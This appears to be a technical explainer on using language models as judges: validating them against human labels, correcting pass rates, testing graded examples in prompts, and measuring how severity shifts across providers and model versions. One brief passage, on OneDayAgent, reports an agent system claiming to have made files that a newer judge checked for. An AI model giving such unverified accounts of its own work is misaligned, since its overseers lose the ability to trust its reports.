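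A test of whether a judge is good enough to use also needs a standard set in advance. SkillsMP's instructions set a target of passing over 90% of good outputs and failing over 90% of bad ones, with 80% on both as the minimum. The Chrome team bases its target on how serious each kind of mistake is. It wants the judge to catch every offensive motto, even if it also rejects some harmless ones. A small test can't show that a judge will do this, because one that catches all 20 offensive mottos in a test might still miss one in seven later.

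Examples shown to the judge can't be used to test it, because they include the answers. Examples used to tune the prompt are nearly as bad for testing, because the developer keeps whichever wording gets them right, and some of those wordings work only on those examples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal changes, such as adjusting the prompt after looking over the judge's disagreements with the labels, as cheating if the same labels are later used to correct the scores.

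The same held-out labels can be used both to test a judge and to correct for its errors only if the items are a random sample of the outputs and nobody changes the judge after seeing the result, as in SkillsMP's instructions. A test set filled with borderline cases makes a judge look worse than it is on ordinary outputs, so error rates measured on it would give the wrong correction. If the developer tests several judges and keeps the best, that judge probably had some luck on those items, so the developer needs a fresh sample to measure its errors fairly.

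### How many labels are enough

For an observed agreement P on n randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(P × (1 − P) / n)

If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of items, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 30 labels and 6 with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula for this margin is also unreliable for small samples. With 27 matches out of 30, it gives a range of 79% to 101%, but agreement can't exceed 100%. Wilson's interval, which works better for small samples, gives 74% to 97%.

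The Chrome team's basic procedure tunes the judge until it agrees with people on about 85% of the items, then tests it on 20 new ones. A sharp fall in the score indicates that the judge has learned only the tuning items. But a judge that really agrees with people 85% of the time will score 75% or less on 20 items about one time in six, so a developer could easily mistake bad luck for a badly tuned judge, or the reverse.

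Before the exam, the Chrome team also recommends *bootstrapping*: drawing random samples from the tuning items, with repeats allowed, and checking how much the score varies. This gives an idea of how much the score depends on a few items. It can't show that the judge works on new items, since every sample contains only items the developer has already tuned it on.

Overall agreement can also hide how few bad outputs the test contained. Suppose 90% of the shop's replies are good. A random sample of 100 then has about 10 bad ones, and if the judge correctly fails 6 of them, the margin of error on that 60% is about 30 points. With 50 bad replies, it would be about 14 points. The practical reason for collecting extra failures is to narrow this margin. Developers who do this should report results for good and bad replies separately, because overall agreement then depends on the mix they chose.

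### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 replies. Held-out labels show that it passes 95% of good replies and fails 60% of bad ones, so it passes the other 40% of the bad ones. If G of the 1,000 replies are good, then

0.95 × G + 0.40 × (1,000 − G) = 700

This simplifies to 0.55 × G = 300, so G is about 545. The corrected pass rate is about 55%, not 70%. The correction formula given earlier reaches the same answer in one step:

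(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.545

Of the 700 replies that passed, about 518 are good and 182 are bad. The shop now knows that about a quarter of the replies it is about to send are bad, but not which ones. A judge like this would fail SkillsMP's minimum standard.

In the example, reusing tuning labels can remove most of the correction. If the judge fails 80% of the bad replies it was tuned on but only 60% of new ones, the shop will put 0.80 into the formula instead of 0.60 and get 67%. The shop couldn't detect this mistake from the calculation alone.

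The correction rests on three assumptions. The human labels must be right, but Yan has seen tired annotators miss as many as half the defects. The judge must do better than chance, meaning that the two rates add up to more than 100%. It must also make errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works when the share of good replies differs between the two sets. But if this month's bad replies have subtler faults than last month's, the old error rates no longer apply.

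The 55% also needs its own margin of error, covering both the sample of replies and the sample of labels. With 50 good and 50 bad labels, the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 69%. Having the judge grade a million more replies would only narrow the margin from about 14 points to 13, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 labels.

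In this case the shop would do better without the judge. If experts graded 100 randomly chosen replies and the shop reported the share that passed, the margin would be about 10 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when correcting a judge by this formula beats using the same number of human labels alone. For the correction to be better, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even under the most favourable conditions. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached it.

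*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the judge. It starts from the human pass rate on a random sample and adjusts it for how typical that sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Say the experts pass 56 of 100 sampled replies, and the judge passes 72 of the same 100 but 70% of all replies. The sample seems slightly better than average, so the estimate drops from 56% by w times the 2-point difference, to 54% if w is 1. A common version of the method sets w to minimise the error. When the judge is poor, w is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

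Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge is worth. If r² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then n labels out of N outputs count for as much as

n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. The judge in the example has an r² of about 0.36, so 100 labels out of 1,000 do the work of about 147, and the margin falls to 8 points. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with a judge below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum.

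The labelled examples must be a random sample of the outputs that the estimate describes. A labelled set from last year will bias the estimate if the share of good replies has changed. The sampling can still favour some items if the analysis accounts for it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study gains precision by collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly.

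The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with human graders. In one set of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human graders, yet tests on its raw verdicts found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the normal 5%. This can happen when a judge's errors favour one side. Such errors can also hide a real difference. In Arawjo's example with artificial data, a new prompt made feedback shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored longer feedback higher, so the raw scores showed no difference. After correction with 15 labels per version, the new prompt led by 1.43 points.

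Using labels from one model to correct another's score also does the most harm when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a test on biology questions in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them put Gemma 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but exaggerated its lead to 14.9 points. A team comparing two models therefore needs a labelled sample from each, and should let people decide if the judge is close to guessing on either one.

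## Do graded examples in the instructions improve a model judge's verdicts?

Suppose the shop adds three passing and three failing replies to its judge's instructions, each with its verdict and the reason. If the judge scores replies from 1 to 10, scored examples could show it how to use the scale, such as by giving an ordinary good reply an 8 and a weak one a 3 instead of a 6. A reply that barely passes and one that barely fails could show where the pass line is. Examples could also settle what a term means, such as by showing that an estimate counts as a delivery date.

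Examples can't make up for knowledge the judge lacks. Suppose the shop doesn't replace kettles that are more than two years old. A judge that hasn't been given this rule will pass a reply promising to replace a three-year-old kettle, no matter how many well-graded replies about cracked lids its instructions include. To prevent that, the shop has to supply the rule or a reference answer.

Whether an experiment can detect a benefit from graded examples depends on what it measures. Examples that only make a judge stricter or more lenient can't change a rank correlation or which of several answers the judge picks as best. The change shows up only when the experiment compares the judge's scores or verdicts directly with people's.

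In experiments so far, graded examples have improved some judges on some tasks and made others worse, and their average effect on agreement with people is close to zero. They have a clearer effect on how strictly judges grade.

### The average effect

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, ran a broad recent comparison, with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The tasks include scoring summaries, recognising irony and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Their test asks whether a model could replace one human labeller. It takes three human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than a tenth, that is, if

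alpha with the model > human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

after an allowance for sampling error. If the three people have an alpha of 0.60, the group that includes the model has to stay above 0.56.

Models passed in 37.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset when their instructions had no examples, and in 35.3% with examples. The difference was larger for some models. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets instead of 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 5 of 17 instead of 7. Of the 13 text and image judges whose rates Omar and colleagues list separately, seven passed equally often either way. A pass-or-fail test is a coarse measure, since a judge can improve a good deal without crossing the threshold. Still, the pass rate on the same test rose to 41.3% when each model answered three differently worded prompts and the majority decided.

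### Essays and instruction following

A study of school essays provides better evidence that examples can help. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score essays on three topics from a public collection. The models scored each essay on four or five criteria, such as ideas, organisation and word choice, and the researchers compared these scores with human scores using Kendall's tau.

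They tried the rubric in three forms. In the first, the judge scored all the criteria in one call. In the second, it scored each criterion in a separate call. The third, which they call the edited rubric, also used separate calls but added background on the task and three scored essays, one strong, one average and one weak. Averaging their figures over the criteria gives these values of tau for the two forms that used separate calls:

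| | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Topic 2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Topic 3 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The edited rubric improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria, but it improved Llama's on five and reduced it on seven. Huynh and colleagues also compare the edited rubric with the all-in-one form, but that comparison mixes the effect of the examples with the benefit of separate calls. Even from the comparison in the table, we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's gain came from the examples and how much from the added background.

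Tau doesn't depend on how severely a judge grades, so GPT-4o must have become better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones, or at least its ranking must have moved closer to the human graders' ranking.

A second task, on how well models follow instructions, includes a test of examples alone. Three experts had rated answers to 50 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. When the judges, like the experts, rated each answer as a whole, adding three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither increase was statistically significant, although Llama's is large enough to be worth testing on more answers. When the judges checked each requirement separately, the edited rubric made almost no difference to GPT-4o's agreement (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's (0.445 to 0.426).

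Huynh and colleagues suggest that the kind of example explains the difference between the two tasks. The sample essays answered the same assignment as the essays the judge was scoring. The sample answers in the second task responded to different instructions with different requirements, so they could illustrate the scale but not what a particular requirement meant. NAEP's anchor papers, like the sample essays, answer the same question as the papers being scored.

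### One example, scored by a model

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) isolated the effect of a single example. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing judges, with four answers to each question. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. The judge got a question right only if it scored the correct answer higher than all the others, so a tie for first counted as a mistake.

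In some conditions, the instructions also contained another question from the same category, such as mathematics or safety, with an answer and its score. The researchers varied whether this answer was good or bad, and also tried examples from a different category. For comparison, they tested a single added sentence that named the most important criterion. In mathematics, for instance, it told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. These are the percentages of questions that the judge got right:

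| Added to the instructions | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| A good answer | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| A bad answer | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| One of each | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| An example from another category | 72.4 | 81.7 |
| A one-sentence criterion | 74.7 | 83.6 |

With one score per answer, an example added 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the apparent advantage of showing a bad answer rather than a good one may be due to chance. Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may more easily distinguish an answer from a known bad one than match it to a known good one.

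An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the examples probably didn't help by showing what makes a good answer in mathematics or safety. More likely, they made the judge use the scale more consistently. The results from averaging eight scores fit this explanation, because averaging also reduces noise, and the examples added nothing once the scores were averaged. Averaging cut the share of questions that ended in a tie from 20.4% to 4.5%. The one-sentence criterion still added about two points after averaging, so it must have done something other than reduce noise. Using the criterion and a bad answer together gave 82.6%, no better than the criterion alone.

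This experiment can't show whether examples graded by people would help, because GPT-5.4 scored the examples itself. A developer who does the same is showing the judge its own standard. The benchmark also wouldn't measure much of the benefit of a human-graded example, because if one made the judge two points stricter on all four answers, the same answer would still win.

### Strictness

Testing how examples affect the line between pass and fail requires pass-or-fail verdicts from people. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts on four chatbots' answers to 1,124 questions about human rights. Two specialists labelled whether each answer was in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Answers that simply approved counted as violations, because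 more patrols produce more arrests, which then seem to confirm the statistics.

Four models judged the answers, first with instructions that named the declaration's principles and then with four examples added. Two examples were acceptable answers and two were violations, and each pair had one clear case and one borderline case. For the 3,356 answers that the specialists had labelled as clearly acceptable or clearly in violation, the judges' errors changed as follows:

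| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 |
| Fanar | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 |

Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, judged only about 2,200 of the answers in each round because its safety filter blocked the rest.

In every row, one kind of error became rarer and the other more common, as happens when a judge's threshold for passing shifts. GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Grok became more lenient, while Fanar, which had been missing three quarters of the violations it judged, became stricter.

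A measure from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise, can separate a moved pass line from better judgement. It is

d′ = z(share of violations caught) + z(share of acceptable answers passed)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. If a judge merely moves its pass line, one term rises, the other falls by about as much, and d′ stays the same. If the judge gets better at telling violations from acceptable answers, d′ rises. From the published counts, d′ went from 2.49 to 2.50 for GPT-4o mini, from 2.30 to 2.28 for Grok, from 2.28 to 2.41 for Gemini and from 1.72 to 1.81 for Fanar. For the first two, the examples changed nothing but strictness. Gemini and Fanar may have improved slightly, although Fanar's filter blocked a somewhat different set of answers each time. Raad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion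 from the error counts.

The judges also differed on 711 answers that the specialists had labelled only partly acceptable. Raad and colleagues subtracted the percentage that each judge flagged from the percentage it passed, so a positive score indicates leniency. Without examples, the scores were −25 for GPT-4o mini, −10 for Gemini, +6 for Grok and +82 for Fanar. With examples, they were −18, −7, +17 and +52. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges shrank from 106 points to 70, but the order of the four did not change. Cushing Weigle found that human essay raters also still differed in severity after training.

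The examples also did not move every judge toward a common pass line. Grok was already on the lenient side and became more so. Adding examples to correct a judge that is too lenient could therefore make it even more lenient.

Agreement rose between every pair of judges. Kappa between Fanar and each of the other three rose from between 0.26 and 0.34 to between 0.52 and 0.56. Since Fanar's d′ hardly changed, most of this increase must come from its stricter pass line. Judges can therefore agree much more after calibration without becoming much better at recognising a violation.

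Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found a change in strictness with ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges were given the correct answers to very hard exam questions and marked 600 responses as right or wrong. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to a long text with detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and several examples. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the bare instruction to 52.4% with the long prompt.

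Those percentages describe a small number of errors. The judges were right about 96.5% of the time, so a typical judge made about 21 errors on 600 answers, and the number of wrong answers it accepted fell from roughly 17 to 11. The long prompt also differed from the short one in much more than its examples, so the examples may not have caused the change. Still, these judges shifted in the opposite direction from three of the four UDHRBench judges, which suggests that examples and detailed rules do not consistently make judges stricter or more lenient.

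In the same study, the ten judges also rated how toxic sentences were, on scales of 1 to 7, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or −3 to 3. On the −3 to 3 scale, they rated sentences as too toxic by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treated 0 as "neutral" and not as the middle of the range. Longer prompts, which described the scale's levels and gave examples, reduced this error, and this scale accounted for most of their benefit for toxicity ratings. They made practically no difference to ratings of positive and negative sentiment, where the judges already matched people closely.

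### Correcting the labels afterwards

If the main problem is that a judge uses the scale differently from people, a developer can convert its labels to the human scale without changing its instructions. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with putting examples in the prompt, across 29 rating tasks and three models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

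The prompt included one example for each possible label, chosen from items on which the human graders agreed. Average accuracy, the share of items on which the judge matched the human label, rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 for Llama. The changes on individual tasks varied much more. Claude's accuracy on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, but its average over the other 28 tasks fell slightly.

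The translation method starts from about 100 items that both the judge and a person have labelled. It writes each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for that label. The judge's rows form a matrix Z and the person's rows a matrix Y. The method then finds the matrix W that makes ZW as close as possible to Y:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Here Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because every row contains a single 1, the formula reduces to counting. Each entry of W is almost exactly

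(items to which the judge gave label a and the person label b) / (items to which the judge gave label a)

For each new item, the method finds the row for the judge's label and replaces that label with the most common human label in the row. Suppose the judge called 40 replies "good", and people called 10 of those good, 25 fair and 5 poor. The method would then change every later "good" from this judge to "fair".

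In a medical task, the judges often labelled queries "non-serious" where a nurse had written "not medical". Translating Claude's labels into the nurse's raised its accuracy on this task from 5.6% to 79.9%, and even one or two labelled items per category gave a large improvement. Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% across all tasks and models.

That average exaggerates the usual benefit because it averages relative changes, so a task that starts near zero can dominate it. For Claude and Llama, two of the 29 tasks account for nearly 90% of the average. Claude's median gain was about 5 percentage points.

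Some of the largest gains may also owe little to the judges' verdicts. On a task about the risk level of medical queries, the three models started at 39.7%, 43.2% and 21.1%, and after translation all three scored between 85.0% and 85.3%. Models that started so far apart are unlikely to have reached nearly the same score by coincidence. If about 85% of the queries had the same human label, a translation table that always returned that label would score about 85% regardless of the judge's verdicts. The paper doesn't report the score for always guessing the most common label, which would have shown whether this happened and which any test of this kind should include.

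Translating a judge's labels can't distinguish texts that the judge labeled the same, because they all receive the same new label. With only two labels, translation can only leave the verdicts as they are, reverse them all or give every text the same verdict. On the one task where the judges chose between two answers, it changed nothing for any of the three models.

The shop could still use the idea if its judge scored replies from 1 to 10 while its experts marked them pass or fail. If the experts failed most replies that the judge scored 7 and passed most that it scored 8, the shop can set the threshold at 8. It would then control the threshold directly, whereas adding examples to the prompt moves it by an unknown amount, possibly in the wrong direction. The shop can also combine the two methods, since examples may help the judge rank replies more accurately before the shop sets the threshold.

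### How many examples, which ones and in what order

More examples don't reliably help. Huynh and colleagues tested essay rubrics with their original 10 to 18 scored samples and with only three. For GPT-4o, the reduction lowered tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first topic and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the second, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller losses. The samples came with explanations of their scores on the first two topics but not on the third. Perhaps extra examples help only when their scores are explained, as Sadler argued for human graders. But the third topic also had a more specific rubric, so the explanations may not be the reason. Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found trends that differed by dataset.

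Extra examples also cost money, because the judge has to process them on every call. In Zheng and colleagues' early test, three sample judgements quadrupled the cost. For the same money, the shop could instead call the judge several times and average the scores, which improved accuracy far more than an example did in Lail and Markham's experiment.

A small set of examples should cover the kinds of output the judge will grade. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of how models write stories, started from 97 stories with human ratings and set aside a fifth of them as possible examples. A program sorted these into groups with similar patterns of scores, and representative stories from the groups went into the judge's prompt. The other four fifths were used to check the judge. Drawing examples from different groups keeps the prompt from filling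 up with stories of one type, but it can't remove errors in the ratings. The averaged human ratings had a reliability of only 0.60, so the score attached to any one story may be off. Choosing examples on which the graders agreed, as van den Burg and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

Agreed examples tend to be easy cases, which do little to show where the line between pass and fail falls. Practitioners disagree about whether to show the judge clear cases or disputed ones. Raad and colleagues included both clear and borderline cases but didn't test them separately. The closest evidence comes from *Bridging the Gap* (2025), in which small open models predicted how people's labels for a text would divide. Examples chosen for their similarity to the new text worked better than examples chosen because people had disagreed about them. The disputed examples gave inconsistent results, and the researchers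 suspect that they confused the models. However, those examples showed the disagreement itself. The experiment didn't test borderline replies with a settled verdict and a reason, which give a judge clearer information.

Choosing a different set of similar examples for each text means that the judge grades replies under slightly different instructions, which is a disadvantage if it is meant to apply one standard. To repeat the grading, an evaluator would also need to know which examples accompanied each reply.

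The order of the examples can also matter. Huynh and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples substantially changed models' accuracy at sorting texts into categories. Raad and colleagues alternated acceptable answers and violations to limit this effect, but used only that one order. A developer can easily check for it by running the judge on the tuning items with the examples reversed. If many verdicts change, they depend partly on the order, and the developer shouldn't attribute an improvement to the examples' content.

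### Why the results differ

The effect of examples depends on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of writing the instructions, one of which added examples of high and low quality. Four open models used them to judge translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the style of instruction only 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained a further 5.6%, because a style that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. An average over several judges can therefore show no effect even when each judge's scores have changed considerably.

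Judges that start far from people's standard have the most to gain. In the same study, Gemma 3 27B gave answers to factual questions an average of 2.29 out of 5 under the plain instructions. This was clearly too low, since most of them were reference answers written by people. Its scores were in the same range as the other judges' when the instructions included graded examples, but also when they only asked for step-by-step reasoning or assigned the judge a role. A study that compares examples only with plain instructions therefore can't rule out that any extra guidance would have worked as well.

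Examples may also suit some tasks better than others. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models of five sizes predict what share of people would give a text a certain label. The prompt included two examples that people had agreed were positive, two that they had agreed were negative and one that had divided them. The examples made the predicted shares more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons on a collection of possible hate speech, but less accurate in all 15 on a collection of chatbot answers. Ni and colleagues could not explain the difference. Predicting how opinion will divide is also harder to learn from examples than a pass line is, because one text with one label gives little information about how many people would have chosen another.

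Research on human graders suggests another reason for the modest results. In McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment, raters became more accurate through practice and feedback, not through learning the standard alone. Examples in a model judge's prompt are equivalent to anchor papers, but the judge gets no feedback on which of its verdicts were wrong. Only the developer sees those mistakes and can revise the instructions in response.

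The shop can't predict from published averages how examples will affect its own judge, so it has to run that judge on the same tuning items with and without them. Only the verdicts that change show whether the examples helped. If 10 of 90 verdicts change and the examples made no real difference, about five should change from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. By the usual 5% standard, at least nine of the ten would have to improve before the shop could rule out luck. Eight would not be enough, because a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 11% of the time. The shop should also count mistakenly passed and mistakenly failed replies separately, because a judge can become stricter or more lenient without changing its overall accuracy.

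## How differently do judges from different providers grade, and can their scores be put on one scale?

The provider may withdraw a judge that the shop has tuned on its own replies, or the shop may want a cheaper model or a second opinion from another company's model. The shop then needs to know whether a 7 from the new judge means the same as a 7 from the old one.

Judges from different providers often grade the same text differently. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, using identical instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 4.56, GPT-5.4 mini 4.05 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 3.67. The judges differed even more in how many failures they reported. When a user was in crisis, Claude marked 30.8% of the chatbot's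 turns as failures and Gemini marked 9.7%.

The shop can't apply one fixed correction per company, because how strict a provider's judges are compared with others varies between benchmarks. Claude, the strictest judge of those messages, was the most lenient in *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow several instructions at once. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of the responses, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 was also lenient in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), where it scored answers 6.1 points out of 100 higher than human experts did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 3.3 points higher than the experts, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), however, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 66.3% nearly matched the experts' 67.7%, and the Claude and Gemini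 judges were stricter.

Sometimes judges from different providers give nearly the same average score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 226 texts with the same rubric. Their averages were 6.09 and 6.11, and they gave the same score to 70% of the texts. These studies used different tasks, rubrics and model versions, so they can't show which of those differences reversed the order of the providers. Because the order varies, the shop can't choose a correction based on the provider alone.

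### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough measurement of severity comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 judges score school essays three times each. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection. Six of the judges came from Anthropic, three from Amazon, two from Meta and one from Qwen. None came from OpenAI or Google, so the results don't show how those companies' models grade.

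ENEM graders score five skills from 0 to 200 each, for a total of 1,000. The table compares each judge's totals with the human ones:

| Judge | Provider | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −56 | 0.51 |
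| Nova Pro | Amazon | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −189 | 0.53 |

The judges' severity varies by 219 points, while their correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 disagree about an essay by more than a fifth of the scale on average, but someone choosing a judge by correlation would think them almost interchangeable.

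The human ENEM scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay. The zero point in the table is therefore uncertain, but the distances between judges don't depend on it. Noise in the human scores also lowers the correlations. Two trained people scored every ASAP essay, which gives a fairer comparison. Across the four sets of English essays, the best judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

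Judges from the same provider differ nearly as much as judges from different providers. Anthropic's six judges span 133 points and Amazon's three span 125. Grouping the 12 judges by provider accounts for about 54% of the variation in their severity, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 27% on average.

Human graders trained on a common standard differed far less than model judges given only the rubric. The two human graders' average scores on each ASAP essay set differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 judges that scored these essays spanned 15 to 33% of it. This comparison favours the humans because the gap between the highest and lowest averages grows with the number of graders, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times larger.

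A judge's severity on one task doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge of the Portuguese essays, yet it scored the English ones too low by 19% of the scale. Rewording the rubric considerably changed which judges were strictest on the English essays, but hardly did so on the Portuguese ones. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones also made some judges much stricter and others more lenient. A correction for severity therefore applies only to the judge, rubric and kind of text it was measured on.

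### New versions of the same judge

Sunkavalli's 12 judges include five pairs of a model and its successor. On the ENEM essays, Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Claude Opus became 19 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Every judge ran on one Amazon platform, so changes in the software that serves the models may have contributed.

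If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well in both. The school might also be unable to switch back, because older models can become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before it had scored the English essays.

A shift of this kind can also be an improvement. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out long computer tasks. One test run scored 80.39% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The team later lost access to that model and rescored the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 77.27%. The newer judge checked that the files the system reported making existed, while the older one had accepted the system's report without checking. Converting the new scores to the old scale would restore the earlier average without reproducing the older judge's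 mistakes, and would make the system look better than it is.

New versions of a model don't always judge more accurately. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of judgments. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But in three of the four sets, the judge chose between two answers, so its severity had no effect. The releases could still differ considerably in how good an answer must be to pass.

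To detect a shift in severity, an evaluator can keep a fixed set of essays, have the old and new versions score all of them, and compare the scores essay by essay. With m essays, the test statistic is

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √m)

and an absolute value above about 2 indicates a real shift. With 20 essays, this test would have caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100 essays. If the differences for individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, 20 essays give the average difference a margin of about 23 points, too wide to detect a shift of 19, while 100 essays give a margin of 10.

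The test needs no human scores, and it works even if the old version is no longer available, as long as its scores for these essays were saved. Sunkavalli also tried detecting shifts by looking for a drop in kappa between the judge's scores and human scores. With 20 essays, this method caught the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it doesn't show how far the scores moved or in which direction. An evaluator still needs human scores to find out which version agrees more closely with people and to correct the new one.

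### Three conversions and one worked score

To convert a judge's scores, an evaluator needs an anchor set, a fixed set of items that both people and the judge have scored. Write H for the people's average on this set, J for the judge's, and S(H) and S(J) for their standard deviations. The simplest conversion adds a constant to every score s:

converted score = s + (H − J)

Matching the mean and spread also stretches or compresses the judge's scale:

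converted score = H + (S(H) / S(J)) × (s − J)

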